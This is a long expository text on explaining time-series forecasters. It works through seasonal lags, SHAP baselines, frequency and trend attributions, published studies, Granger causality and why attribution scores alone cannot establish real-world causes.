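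The exact graph for Yule's sunspot forecaster would have arrows only from lags 1 and 2. A forecaster that adds 0.5 times lag 1 to 0.3 times lag 2 has the same graph but produces no cycle. The sum and the product of the two lags also share this graph. Even a correct graph therefore shows only which inputs the model relies on, and the same is true of a method that locates every signal exactly. Neither shows what rule the model applies to its inputs, why training led to that rule, or what causes the sunspot cycle.

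## Seasonal patterns and the lags that stand for them

Yule's sunspot forecaster produces an eleven-year cycle from lags 1 and 2. A forecaster that copied the value from eleven years earlier would produce the same cycle from lag 11 alone. Attributions for two good forecasters of the same series can therefore highlight entirely different lags. This makes it risky to infer a season from a highlighted lag, as Shukla did with lag 12.

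### Three rules for one yearly wave

Take a monthly series that is a pure wave with a period of twelve months and an average of zero. Each month moves the wave along by 30 degrees. At least three rules forecast it without error:

- *Copying:* $x_t = x_{t-12}$, because the wave repeats every year.
- *Sign flip:* $x_t = -x_{t-6}$, because half a year earlier the wave was at the opposite point.
- *Two recent values:* $x_t = 1.732\,x_{t-1} - x_{t-2}$, which is Yule's equation with $2\cos 30° = 1.732$.

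Suppose the wave reaches its peak of 1 in July. Lag 12 is then 1, lag 6 is −1, lag 1 is cos 30° = 0.866 and lag 2 is cos 60° = 0.5, so all three rules forecast 1. The rules are linear and every lag averages zero, so the marginal SHAP score of a lag is its weight times its value. The rule that copies lag 12 gives it a score of +1. The rule that flips the sign of lag 6 gives it a score of (−1) × (−1) = +1. The rule that uses the two most recent values gives lag 1 a score of 1.732 × 0.866 = +1.5 and lag 2 a score of −0.5.

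An analyst who saw one large score at lag 6 might well report a half-yearly cycle, although this series has none. The score still correctly shows that the forecaster relies on lag 6. If a strike had cut last July's value from 1 to 0.4, the copying rule would forecast 0.4 this July and the other two would still forecast 1. Marginal scores show which past month could distort each forecast in this way, but not how long the cycle is.

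Conditional replacement removes the difference between the rules. To calculate it, we need to know how the lags vary together, so suppose that

$$x_t = a\cos(30°\,t) + b\sin(30°\,t),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are independent normal variables with an average of zero and the same variance. The correlation between two values $k$ months apart is then $\cos(30° k)$. If only lag 1 is known, the expected forecast is 0.866 × 0.866 = 0.75. If only lag 2 is known, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Lag 12 fixes the forecast at 1 by itself, and so do lags 1 and 2 together, because two neighbouring points determine the whole wave. The table shows how much each lag changes the expected forecast in each order.

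| Order in which the lags become known | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 12 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 12, 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2, 1, 12 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2, 12, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 12, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 12, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The averages are the conditional SHAP scores. They are the same for the copying rule, the rule with two recent values and any mixture of the two, because these models make the same forecast for every window the wave can produce. If the analyst also includes lag 6, the scores of lags 1, 2, 6 and 12 become 0.25, 0.08, 0.33 and 0.33, and the sign-flip rule has those scores too. Conditional scores show how information about the wave is spread across the lags, so we can't use them to identify which rule a forecaster applies.

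### Why training often favours lag 12

Real data are noisy, and noise gives training a reason to prefer some rules. Add independent noise with variance $s^2$ to every observation, including the one being forecast. The copying rule then makes an error equal to this July's noise minus last July's, with a variance of $2s^2$. The sign flip adds two noise terms instead of subtracting them, which also gives $2s^2$. With two recent values, the variance is

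$$(1 + 1.732^2 + 1^2)\,s^2 = 5s^2.$$

Noise therefore rules out the two recent values in favour of the other rules, but the copying rule and the sign flip remain tied.

A regression fitted to all twelve lags would differ from all three. If the noise is small compared with the wave and there is plenty of data, least squares gives lag $k$ a weight of about $\cos(30° k)/6$. This averages out much of the noise and reduces the error variance to about $1.17s^2$. At the July peak, lags 6 and 12 then tie for the highest marginal score, about 0.17. This regression is the most accurate of these forecasters, but its attributions look the least like a yearly cycle.

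Adding a half-yearly component makes the sign-flipped lag 6 forecast wrong, while copying lag 12 still works. Suppose the component adds 0.3 to the July peak, for a total of 1.3. It also adds 0.3 six months earlier, so lag 6 is −0.7 and flipping its sign gives 0.7. Copying lag 12 gives the correct 1.3. In the regression on twelve lags, the weight on lag 6 falls to zero and the weight on lag 12 doubles to 0.33. Each further component with its own shape within the year moves more weight to lag 12. If the seasonal pattern can have any shape, copying lag 12 is the only exact rule within a twelve-month window.

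This is probably part of the reason lag 12 does so well on real monthly data, where holiday peaks and summer plateaus look nothing like a smooth wave. But even a perfect score for lag 12 doesn't establish the length of the cycle. Copying lag 12 is equally exact for patterns that repeat every two, three, four or six months, since all of those periods divide twelve.

### A July forecast measured against two baselines

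The choice of baseline determines how much of a season appears in the scores. Suppose a model forecasts this July by copying last July's value of 135, the average over all months is 100, and the average July is 130. Lag 12 then scores 135 − 100 = +35 against all months and 135 − 130 = +5 against other Julys. Both scores are correct. The +35 is how far the forecast is above a typical month, and 30 of it is the ordinary difference between July and the rest of the year. The remaining 5 is how far the forecast is above a typical July.

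With the all-month baseline, lag 12's scores over a year follow the seasonal pattern. They are close to zero in months whose usual value is about 100, even though the model copies lag 12 in every month.

In a growing series, the same score also contains the trend. For July 1959, a model that copied lag 12 in the airline data would forecast 491 thousand passengers. Lag 12 averages 231 thousand over Shukla's training rows, so its score would be +260 thousand. Over the July rows alone, it averages 284 thousand, so only 53 thousand of the score comes from July being a busy month. The other 207 thousand comes from growth since the years used as the baseline.

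Most explanation methods need a baseline that represents the absence of a feature. This is usually black pixels for images and zero or the mean for tables, but Rezaei and Liu (2024) point out in *Explanation Space* that it isn't clear what absence would be in a time series. Comparing a window with twelve identical averages measures season and trend together, because the averages have neither, while comparing it with a typical July window, which already includes the season, measures only what was unusual about this year.

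### The autorelevance study

Simulated series let researchers check whether highlighted lags match the equation that produced the data. Cardenas and colleagues did this for several forecasting models that use only past values. Their autorelevance function is the single-lag replacement described earlier. Their partial autorelevance function uses Shapley's formula to divide among the lags the reduction in squared error relative to a forecast with every lag set to its training average. Missing lags are replaced with the model's own one-step-ahead predictions. Both functions average over the test data, so they describe a model in general rather than a single forecast.

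Each simulated series had 1,000 values, with the last 200 held back for testing. One followed

$$x_t = 0.4\,x_{t-1} - 0.5\,x_{t-3} + \text{noise}.$$

Lags 1 and 3 had the largest scores, both for an automatically selected linear model and for a neural network with two LSTM layers. For the linear model, the autorelevance function was correctly close to zero at lag 2. Cardenas and colleagues present lag 2 as the interesting case, but ordinary autocorrelation is also close to zero there. From the equation, the autocorrelations at lags 1 to 4 are 0.42, −0.04, −0.52 and −0.42. Lag 4 is a harder test because it has no direct effect but correlates with the series as strongly as lag 1 does. The method passed this test by ranking lags 1 and 3 above lag 4 for both models.

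A second series used the same weights but added three past random shocks to the equation. The selection procedure chose a model with five lags and no shocks, and lags 1 and 3 again had the highest scores. Lag 2 now had a small score. This is also right, even though lag 2 has zero weight in the equation, because which lags have weight can depend on how we write the equation. If we rewrite the process using only past values, the shocks give lag 2 a weight of about 0.28, compared with 0.60 for lag 1 and −0.70 for lag 3.

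The most relevant test for seasonal data used a series in which lag 12 acts as a switch. Its next value is $\tanh(z_t)$ plus noise, where $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and

$$z_t = v\,x_{t-1}x_{t-12} + 0.15 + w_1\tanh(x_{t-1}) + w_{12}\tanh(x_{t-12}) + w_{13}\tanh(x_{t-13}).$$

The four weights depend on whether lag 12 is above zero:

| Regime | $v$ | $w_1$ | $w_{12}$ | $w_{13}$ |
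|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 12 at or below zero | 0.15 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.15 |
| Lag 12 above zero | 0.60 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.45 |

The series mostly follows its latest value when lag 12 is low. When lag 12 is high, the series tends to move in the opposite direction to last year's value, and the product of lags 1 and 12 matters four times as much.

Cardenas and colleagues trained a convolutional network on windows of 48 values. Lags 1, 12 and 13 clearly stood out in every version of the scores. They also fitted a seasonal linear model, which has no regimes and no products, and its scores were mainly on the same lags. They take this as a sign that the method recovers meaningful structure even from a linear model of a nonlinear process. But the selected model has the form

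$$\hat{x}_t = \phi\,x_{t-1} + \Phi\,x_{t-12} - \phi\Phi\,x_{t-13},$$

apart from a constant. It contains no other lags, so the scores could hardly have gone anywhere else.

The two sets of scores identify the same lags as the ones the models rely on, but they don't show that lag 12 works as a switch in the data or that the network learned the switch. The network's squared error on the test data was 0.4786, slightly worse than the linear model's 0.4699. It may have learned the regimes imperfectly or learned something close to the linear rule, and lags 1, 12 and 13 would stand out in either case.

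### Lag 12 after the season has been removed

Cardenas and colleagues first transformed the airline series in the usual way, by taking logarithms, then the change from one month to the next, and then subtracting the same month's change from a year earlier. Lags 1, 12 and 13 stood out for both the classic seasonal model and a neural network. Lag 9 also scored high for the neural network.

The classic airline model forecasts from the random shocks of 1, 12 and 13 months earlier rather than directly from past values, so Cardenas and colleagues fitted a linear stand-in that approximates its forecasts from lags, and calculated the Shapley-based scores for the stand-in. Rewriting the model by hand gives similar results and shows that the three highlighted lags are the right ones. With the weights reported earlier for this series, −0.40 and −0.56, the model is equivalent to one with a weight of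 −0.56 on lag 12, −0.40 on lag 1, −0.22 on lag 13, −0.16 on lag 2 and smaller weights on the other lags of the past year and a half.

But lag 12 has a negative weight here, which is the opposite of copying last year. The transformation has already removed the repeating yearly pattern, so the lag 12 term is a correction. If traffic rose unusually fast last July, the model predicts that part of the jump will not recur.

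An extreme case makes this clearer. Suppose a model always forecasts zero on the transformed scale. It relies on nothing, so every lag has a score of zero under any method. Undoing the transformation turns its forecast for July 1960 into

$$535 \times \frac{548}{472} = 621,$$

which is June's figure multiplied by last year's growth from June to July. The true figure was 622. The analyst's preprocessing produced this entire seasonal forecast, so attributions that start from the transformed values miss all of it.

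Lag 9 has no obvious calendar meaning. Cardenas and colleagues say the network forecast less well than the seasonal model, and they treat the seasonal model's scores as closer to what one would expect. But in their appendix, the network's error is lower, at 0.5100 against 0.5719 for the seasonal model, so we can't dismiss lag 9's score on the grounds that the network forecast badly. The network may have found something useful at lag 9, or it may have picked up a chance pattern in a transformed series of only 131 values.

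### Patterns that have no place in the window

A trend or a frequency isn't located at any particular lag. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that classifies a single wave by its frequency. The distance between the highlighted peaks matters, not which peaks they are. When several waves are added together, they consider it impossible for a person to work out the model's strategy from highlighted points.

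Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, tested this with ten kinds of simulated series. In four of them, the class depended on whether a short distinctive shape was present. The shape took up a fifth of the series and appeared at the start, in the middle, at the end or at a random position. In the other six, the class depended on a property of the whole series, either the frequency, amplitude or phase (how far along its cycle the wave starts) of its strongest wave. For each property, there was a simple kind of series with one wave and a complex kind with ten.

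They trained six neural networks and applied Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (another method based on a network's internal calculations), LIME and Kernel SHAP. The methods systematically failed to give relevant explanations when the class depended on one of the hidden properties. Poor classifiers can't account for this, since *What about the Latent Space?* reports that the networks were right on 91% to 97% of the series sorted by frequency and 92% to 100% of those sorted by amplitude. The explanations were generally better for series with a distinctive shape, although the networks were right on only 62% to 93% of those. Phase was the exception for the two ordinary LSTM networks, which did little better than chance on it.

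The experiments also included vibration recordings from machine bearings, where the relevant patterns are known to be hidden. The three networks the paper reports for these data reached at least 98% accuracy. An earlier workshop paper on the same problem, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, notes that the problem matters in medicine because doctors commonly analyse signals such as brain waves by frequency.

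Calling some of these results failures is slightly harsh, because the map can be accurate. If a network measures amplitude by averaging the height of the wave over the whole series, it relies on nearly every value, and a map that highlights nearly every value records that correctly. The map is still useless to a reader because it marks individual values and doesn't show that the network is measuring amplitude. Schröder and colleagues suggest looking at the map first. If one segment stands out, the network has probably found a local shape. If the map is unreadable, comparing the series with a similar one from the other class may be more helpful. They also recommend extracting the frequencies beforehand and training on those when an analyst already suspects that frequency matters.

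### Scores for frequencies

An analyst can also keep the trained model and explain its output in terms of frequencies instead of moments. Any window of values can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Vielhaben and colleagues add two steps in front of a network, one that splits the input into frequencies and one that reassembles it. The network's output doesn't change, but an attribution method can now score the frequencies between the two steps. In a network that judged a speaker's sex from a voice recording, the scores for moments were spread fairly evenly over the loud parts. The frequency scores were concentrated between 180 and 200 Hz, a pitch typical of female voices, and at multiples of that pitch.

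Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend this idea to other ways of taking a series apart. They start from Integrated Gradients, which moves in small steps from a baseline window to the actual one and adds up how much the output responds to each input along the way. Their method takes these steps in the new units. If $T$ turns a window into components $z_1, z_2, \dots$ and $T^{-1}$ reassembles them, the score of component $i$ is

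$$(z_i - \hat{z}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial (f \circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\,dt,$$

where $\hat{z}_i$ is the component's baseline value and the integral runs along the straight line from the baseline to the actual window. The scores still add up to the difference in output. Frequencies need complex numbers, for which Kechris and colleagues derive a matching formula.

For a linear forecaster with a baseline of zero, the score of a frequency is what the model would forecast from that frequency alone. A twelve-month window of the pure yearly wave contains only the yearly frequency, so that frequency has a score of 1 under the copying rule, the sign flip and the rule with two recent values. All three rules therefore have the same explanation in terms of frequency, with the correct cycle, even though their lists of lags looked unrelated.

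A forecaster that only repeats lag 1 has no seasonal rule and trails the wave by a month, so it would forecast 0.866 at the July peak, yet the yearly frequency would again have the entire score. Frequency scores reflect what the window contains as well as what the model does with it. In Kechris and colleagues' formula for a simple network, the score of a frequency is proportional to its strength in the input times the amount by which the network amplifies it. To separate the two, an analyst could feed the model waves of equal strength and compare its responses.

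In one experiment, Kechris and colleagues built a network by hand so that they would know exactly how it worked. The network had to separate waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz, and one of its two filters let through frequencies below 2.5 Hz while the other let through those above. The scores for individual time points rose and fell regularly without any clear meaning. The scores for frequencies were concentrated at 1 Hz for one class and 4 Hz for the other.

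They also examined a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. When its estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, the scores were highest at the true heart rate and at twice that frequency. When it was off by almost 27 beats, the highest scores were at frequencies unrelated to the heart, such as those caused by arm movement. Because they knew the true heart rate, they could use the scores to identify a specific error, much as LIME had been used to find the flaw in the newsgroup classifier.

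In a deletion test on the same network, deleting the top 3% of frequency components changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of moments. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each frequency runs through the whole window. Deleting a few frequencies can therefore alter every value, while deleting 3% of the moments leaves the other 97% unchanged.

### Scores for trend and season

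The example closest to ordinary forecasting uses an early version of TimesFM, Google's foundation model. Kechris and colleagues gave it an artificial series with exponential growth and a seasonal pattern, and split the input into a trend and a season with STL, a standard method. The forecast for the next step was off by only 0.2. The trend accounted for +7.5 and the season for −1.96, close to the true components. Further ahead, the error grew to 2.14, and the trend's score was 21% away from the true trend, while the season's was only 5% away from the true season. They conclude that TimesFM gives the trend too little weight in long forecasts.

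That is more useful than a list of highlighted lags, because it tells a developer which part of the forecast to examine. But the result comes from a single artificial series, in which the correct split between trend and season was known. With real data, a different STL setting could assign more of a rise to trend or to season, and so change how much of the shortfall is attributed to each. The scores also don't show why the forecast fell short. TimesFM might continue exponential growth as a straight line, or it might pull all long forecasts towards the recent average.

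Kechris and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen set of components can give clean-looking but misleading maps. Their method also needs gradients, so it can't explain boosted trees like Shukla's.

In *TsSHAP*, Raykar, Jati and colleagues (2023) avoid gradients by explaining a substitute model. They collect the forecasts that the original model made, or would have made, at many past dates and train boosted trees to reproduce them. The trees use inputs that a person can name, in seven families: lags, seasonal lags, statistics of recent values, statistics of the whole history, dates and times, holidays, and trend. The researchers then use SHAP scores for the trees to explain the original model.

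They tested TsSHAP on six forecasters, some simple enough that the right explanation was obvious. One predicted weekly jeans sales by repeating the value from 52 weeks earlier. TsSHAP gave lag 52 the highest score, and a plot of the forecast against lag 52 was a straight line, as expected. For a forecaster that averaged the last six weeks, TsSHAP ranked the six-week mean highest.

The scores describe the substitute trees rather than the forecaster itself, which matters when the forecaster is more complicated. Raykar and colleagues found that the trees imitated complex models less accurately than simple ones. They also altered the series slightly and measured how well changes in the scores correlated with changes in the forecasts. For explanations of a model's general behaviour, even the best forecaster had an average correlation of only 0.24, although it was about 0.65 for explanations of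 single forecasts.

They explained a forecast from Prophet, which fits trend, seasonal and holiday curves to dates. A discount and the start of a quarter pushed the forecast up, while the year and the highest sales of the last six weeks pushed it down. Prophet has no input for the highest recent sales. Past sales affect its forecasts only through the curves it fits to them, so the score for highest recent sales describes a shortcut the trees learned. The week of the year, the month and lag 52 can also carry almost the same information in a seasonal series, so which of them gets the credit depends partly on the trees rather than on the forecaster being explained.

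### What people do with the scores

In *TSFeatLIME*, Ma, McAreavey and Liu (2024) tested whether explanations of this general type help people predict a forecaster's behaviour. Their version of LIME perturbs a series by removing its moving average, swapping blocks of what remains and adding the average back, which keeps the altered series fairly realistic. Besides lags, its linear model can use the mean of the last few values or of a longer stretch of history. These averages describe the recent level of a series, and one taken over a whole year would hide the seasonal pattern completely.

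Weighting the altered series by their closeness to the unaltered one, as the original LIME does, made the linear model match the neural network much more closely. With lags as inputs, the average deviation between the two for furniture sales fell from 8.1% to 2.4%. Replacing lags with means made little difference to accuracy, so the choice between them could depend on which readers understand better.

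They then recruited 160 people online, half of them with a background in computer science. Each person saw twelve months of sales and the network's forecast, and answered questions such as whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay the same if sales in December 2016 had been higher. Half of each group also saw the scores and, after each answer, a text about how to read them. Participants could earn up to eight points.

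Among people without a computer science background, those with explanations did better (p = .021). Based on the published test statistic, a randomly chosen person with explanations outscored one without about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Among computer scientists, the figure was 50%, and explanations made no detectable difference (p = .958). Ma and colleagues conclude that explanations were significantly more effective for people outside computer science. The study doesn't quite establish that, because a rough comparison of the two effects gives a p-value of about 0.11.

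The task also suited the method. LIME's scores here are slopes, and people were told in the text that a positive score means the forecast rises when the input does. Anyone who learned that rule could answer correctly without knowing why December mattered. Satisfaction was an even weaker guide to understanding. Almost everyone found the interface helpful, including those who never saw an explanation, and nearly half of the computer scientists who saw explanations said these made them more confident, although they scored no better.

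### Behind a yearly peak

Suppose a gas supplier's monthly income peaks every January, and every method shows that the forecaster relies on a yearly cycle. The peak could come from cold weather, from people spending more time at home over the holidays, or from the supplier sending out annual bills in January. If all three would have produced the same monthly figures, a forecaster trained on those figures would be the same whatever the cause, and so would its scores for lag 12, the yearly frequency and the seasonal component.

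The three explanations have different consequences. A mild winter would lower the peak only if weather causes it. If billing causes it and the supplier moved its billing date to March, a forecaster that copies lag 12 would predict a January peak that doesn't come. Adding a holiday column, as TsSHAP can, helps only when the holiday doesn't always coincide with the other possible causes in the data. In monthly data, Christmas always falls in December, so a Christmas column would be identical to a December column.

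The date of Easter changes from year to year, so we can check a holiday explanation against the airline series. Easter dates alone don't explain the changes in traffic between March and April. In 1959, Easter was on 29 March, and traffic fell from 406 thousand passengers in March to 396 thousand in April. In 1960, Easter was on 17 April, and traffic rose from 419 to 461 thousand. The difference looks like a holiday effect, which a forecaster relying on the previous spring would have missed. But Easter was also late in 1954 and 1957, on 18 and 21 April, and traffic fell from March to April in both years. Shukla's sixteen inputs didn't include Easter dates.

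## What a model relies on and what causes the outcome

Cold weather, holidays and billing dates could each produce the same January peak in a gas supplier's income. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know what would happen if one of them changed. She can change the number she feeds to the forecaster, or the thing in the world that the number measures. SHAP and LIME change only the number. Janzing and colleagues use separate symbols for the true feature of an object and the matching input to the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but overwriting the input doesn't change the true feature.

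### Ice cream and electric fans

Suppose a shop sells ice cream and electric fans. A hot week raises ice cream sales at once. It also leads people to order fans, which the shop delivers and records a week later. Let $Z$ be a week's temperature, $X$ the same week's ice cream sales and $Y$ the next week's fan sales, all measured from their usual level for the time of year:

$$X = Z + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = Z.$$

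The temperature has a variance of 1 and is independent from week to week, and the noise in ice cream sales has a variance of 0.25. The forecaster's only input is ice cream sales, whose variance is 1.25. Their covariance with fan sales is 1, so the best weight is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the best forecast of $Y$ is $0.8X$.

After a week with $X = 2$, the model forecasts fan sales 1.6 above normal. The average of $X$ is zero, so SHAP correctly gives $X$ a score of +1.6. The model also forecasts well, removing 80% of the variance in fan sales.

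Suppose the shop halves the price of ice cream in a week of ordinary temperature, and this raises $X$ to 2. The model again forecasts 1.6, with the same SHAP score, but fan sales stay at their normal level because cheaper ice cream doesn't make people buy fans. A manager who took the score to mean that ice cream sales increase fan sales would be left with unsold fans.

The same thing happens on a larger scale if we don't subtract the usual level for the time of year. Both products then sell best every summer, and each series helps to forecast the other. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the well-known example of ice cream sales and drownings. In a higher-stakes example from García-García and colleagues, a model may correctly learn that places with more police have more crime, because governments send police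 where crime is high, but cutting police numbers on that basis would be disastrous.

Hidden drivers can even reverse the sign of an effect. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg, simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service. They trained boosted trees to predict renewals from eight inputs, which left out how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs they ran into. The SHAP scores suggested that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew and that customers with bigger discounts were less likely to. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, running into one makes it less likely, and a discount makes it slightly more likely. Customers who needed the product reported more of their bugs, got smaller discounts and renewed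 more often.

Advertising also got positive scores, although it had no effect on renewal in the simulation. This time the drivers were measured. Advertising spending depended on how much customers used the product and how recently it had been upgraded, and the trees used spending as a summary of both. Dillon and colleagues corrected the error with double machine learning, which predicts both advertising and renewal from the other inputs, then checks whether the unexplained part of advertising predicts the unexplained part of renewal. They found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The method can only adjust for measured drivers.

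The scores for the regional economy did match its true effect. The simulation drew that input independently of everything else, and Dillon and colleagues conclude that a predictive model captures causal effects only for inputs that are independent of the other inputs and of unmeasured drivers. Neighbouring lags of a time series are seldom independent of each other, so they usually fail this condition.

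### Granger causality

Time series record the order of events, which tables of customers usually don't. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger based a definition of causality on that order. A series $X$ Granger-causes a series $Y$ if past values of $X$ and $Y$ together forecast $Y$ better than past values of $Y$ alone. To test this, an analyst typically fits one regression on the past of $Y$ and another that adds the past of $X$, then checks whether the error falls by more than chance would explain.

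Ice cream sales pass this test as a predictor of fan sales. Past fan sales reflect older temperatures, which carry no information about the latest one, so a forecast based on them alone has an error variance of 1. Adding last week's ice cream sales reduces it to 0.2. Past fan sales don't help to forecast ice cream sales, so the analyst would find a clear one-way influence from ice cream sales to fan sales.

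The problem remains when the weather is more realistic. If each week's temperature has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous week's, past fan sales alone reduce the error variance to 0.36, and adding ice cream sales still reduces it further, to 0.15. But if the analyst adds temperature as a third series, ice cream sales no longer improve the forecast and fail the test.

A causal reading therefore assumes that no unmeasured driver affects both series. It also requires data frequent enough to separate cause from effect. In monthly totals, many fan deliveries would fall in the same month as the heat that prompted them. The relationship must be stable over the period studied, and the regression must be able to represent its shape. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) notes that researchers typically assume a time series is strictly stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't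 change over time. Anticipation can also make a causal reading wrong. If the shop orders fans each April because it expects a hot summer, the orders will help to forecast sales they didn't cause.

Anokhina and colleagues used Granger tests on two medical datasets to show that a patient's visits are not independent. They tested whether measurements from one visit help to predict those at the next. They point out that Granger causality is not true causality, but they didn't need true causality to show that the visits are related.

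A Granger test and a SHAP ranking can easily agree, because a forecaster learns to rely on inputs that improve its forecasts and the test detects the same improvement. Their agreement about ice cream would therefore add little evidence of a causal effect.

### Effects that pass through another input

Ice cream sales have a score but no effect on fans. An input can also have an effect but a score of zero, when it influences the outcome only through another input. Take the forecaster that multiplies lag 1 by 0.8, and suppose the series is the water level of a small reservoir, measured from its average, and that the reservoir loses a fifth of any excess each day. If someone added enough water two days ago to raise the level by 1, yesterday's level was 0.8 higher as a result, and today's will be 0.64 higher. Marginal SHAP gives lag 2 a score of zero because the model never reads it. The zero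 is also correct about lag 2's direct effect on the reservoir, since lag 2 affects today's level only through lag 1. It doesn't mean that the added water made no difference to today's level.

García-García and colleagues describe the same problem in economic policy. A tax cut raises disposable income, which raises consumer spending. If a model predicts spending from both the tax cut and income, SHAP may attribute most of the forecast to income because income is closer to the outcome. The tax cut, which is the one input a finance minister controls, would then get a low score.

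### The argument from interventions

The philosopher James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that to explain an outcome causally is to show how it would have been different if its causes had been different. He has in mind an intervention that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome in no other way. Nobody has to be able to carry it out. We can't heat a city by five degrees for a week, but we can still ask what would happen to fan sales if its temperature rose. His account supports an argument about the limits of attributions:

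1. To say why an input mattered in the world is to say what would happen to the outcome if someone intervened on the thing that the input measures.
2. An attribution is calculated from the model, the input window and a reference distribution.
3. Different causal structures can produce the same model and the same distribution.
4. Those structures can differ in what an intervention would do.
5. So attributions alone do not settle why an input mattered in the world.

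The shop illustrates the third and fourth premises. The table shows three ways fan sales could arise. In each, all the variables are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and the weeks are independent of each other.

| Where fan sales come from | SHAP score at $X = 2$ | Average $Y$ if someone sets $X$ to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only: $Y = Z$ | +1.6 | 0 |
| Ice cream sales only: $Y = 0.8X$ + noise of variance 0.2 | +1.6 | 1.6 |
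| Both, in opposite directions: $Y = 1.6X - Z$ | +1.6 | 3.2 |

In every row, $X$ has a variance of 1.25, $Y$ has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 1. These figures completely describe the sales data, so more years of the same records would not help distinguish the rows. Other mixtures of the two influences fit equally well, with an effect from 0 to 1.6 per unit of ice cream sales. The forecaster is $0.8X$ in every case.

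Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* notes that causal graphs with different arrows can be indistinguishable without data from interventions. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, start from the premise that it is generally impossible to recover causes from observations alone. They consider it implausible that any combination of observational data could remove one common source of misleading scores. Rozenfeld expects any explanation method that uses only the model and the data to have some kind of problem.

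### Conditions under which a score reveals a cause

The argument says that different structures *can* produce the same data. With enough assumptions, only one may be left. Cheng and colleagues study a simple score, which is the average change in a model's prediction when one yes-or-no input switches from 0 to 1 and the others keep their real values. They prove that this score is nonzero for exactly the direct causes of the outcome if four conditions hold:

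- The data include every relevant variable.
- Variables are independent in the data only where the causal graph implies it, an assumption known as faithfulness.
- The model reproduces the true conditional probabilities exactly.
- None of the inputs is an effect of the outcome.

In forecasting, the inputs come before the outcome, which nearly guarantees the last condition. The condition about relevant variables is much harder to meet, and it is the one that fails for the fans.

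Cheng and colleagues also prove results for cases with hidden causes. In their terms, ice cream sales are a proxy, an observed effect of a hidden direct cause. They consider a proxy a suitable substitute for that cause. This is reasonable for an analyst checking whether the forecaster has learned anything relevant to fan sales, but it doesn't help a manager decide whether to promote ice cream.

Hidden causes can also produce nonzero scores for inputs that aren't even proxies. Suppose the forecaster gets a second input $D$, the extra ice cream sold because of price cuts, so that $X = Z + D + \text{noise}$, and the shop cuts prices without regard to the weather. Those extra sales reveal nothing about the temperature, so the best forecast subtracts them:

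$$0.8\,(X - D).$$

The model now has a negative weight on price cuts, so an above-average $D$ gets a negative SHAP score. But price cuts don't reduce fan sales. They only help the model estimate the temperature from ice cream sales. Cheng and colleagues suggest catching this error by testing whether an input is associated with the outcome. Price cuts are statistically independent of fan sales, so an analyst can rule them out as a cause.

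Martin and Haufe call such an input a suppressor and give a medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the measured glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise},$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. Shapley values for predicting diabetes from $G$ and $C$ are negative for large breakfasts. This doesn't mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. It means that a large breakfast accounts for a high reading that would otherwise suggest the disease.

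Looking at each input alone would avoid the error, because breakfast by itself is unrelated to diabetes. But it would miss inputs that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two random yes-or-no inputs. Their example doesn't quite work with the values 0 and 1 that they use, because learning that one input is 1 raises the expected product from a quarter to a half. With −1 and 1, neither input alone helps predict the product, but the two together determine it.

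Their own method, cc-Shapley, keeps the combinations but treats the other inputs as if someone had set them by hand. It correctly gives breakfast a score of zero, but it requires a known causal graph and doesn't remove every misleading association. If we apply the formula to the shop, with ice cream sales and temperature as inputs, ice cream sales of 2 still score 0.8. This is the average of 1.6, which ice cream sales add to the prediction of fan sales when the temperature is unknown, and 0, which they add when it is fixed.

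### Two objections to the argument

A defender of SHAP can reply that it does explain the forecast causally, because a program's inputs cause its output. If someone had entered 0 for ice cream sales, the forecast would have been 0 instead of 1.6. By Woodward's standard, the score of +1.6 therefore explains why the model made that forecast. Janzing and colleagues base their case for marginal replacement on the same point.

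This is correct, and it is consistent with the argument's conclusion, which is about fan sales and not the forecast of fan sales. The distinction can matter even when people act on the forecast. If the shop automatically orders fans whenever the forecast is high, a price cut on ice cream causes a delivery of fans. SHAP helps explain that delivery, but it doesn't explain why customers buy fans.

The other objection is that scientists often learn about the world from models. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that we can learn about a phenomenon from a model even if we can't follow its calculations. In her view, the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. One of her examples is a neural network that recognizes skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have good evidence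 that a lesion's appearance is related to the disease, so the network can add to their understanding. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces lacks comparable evidence.

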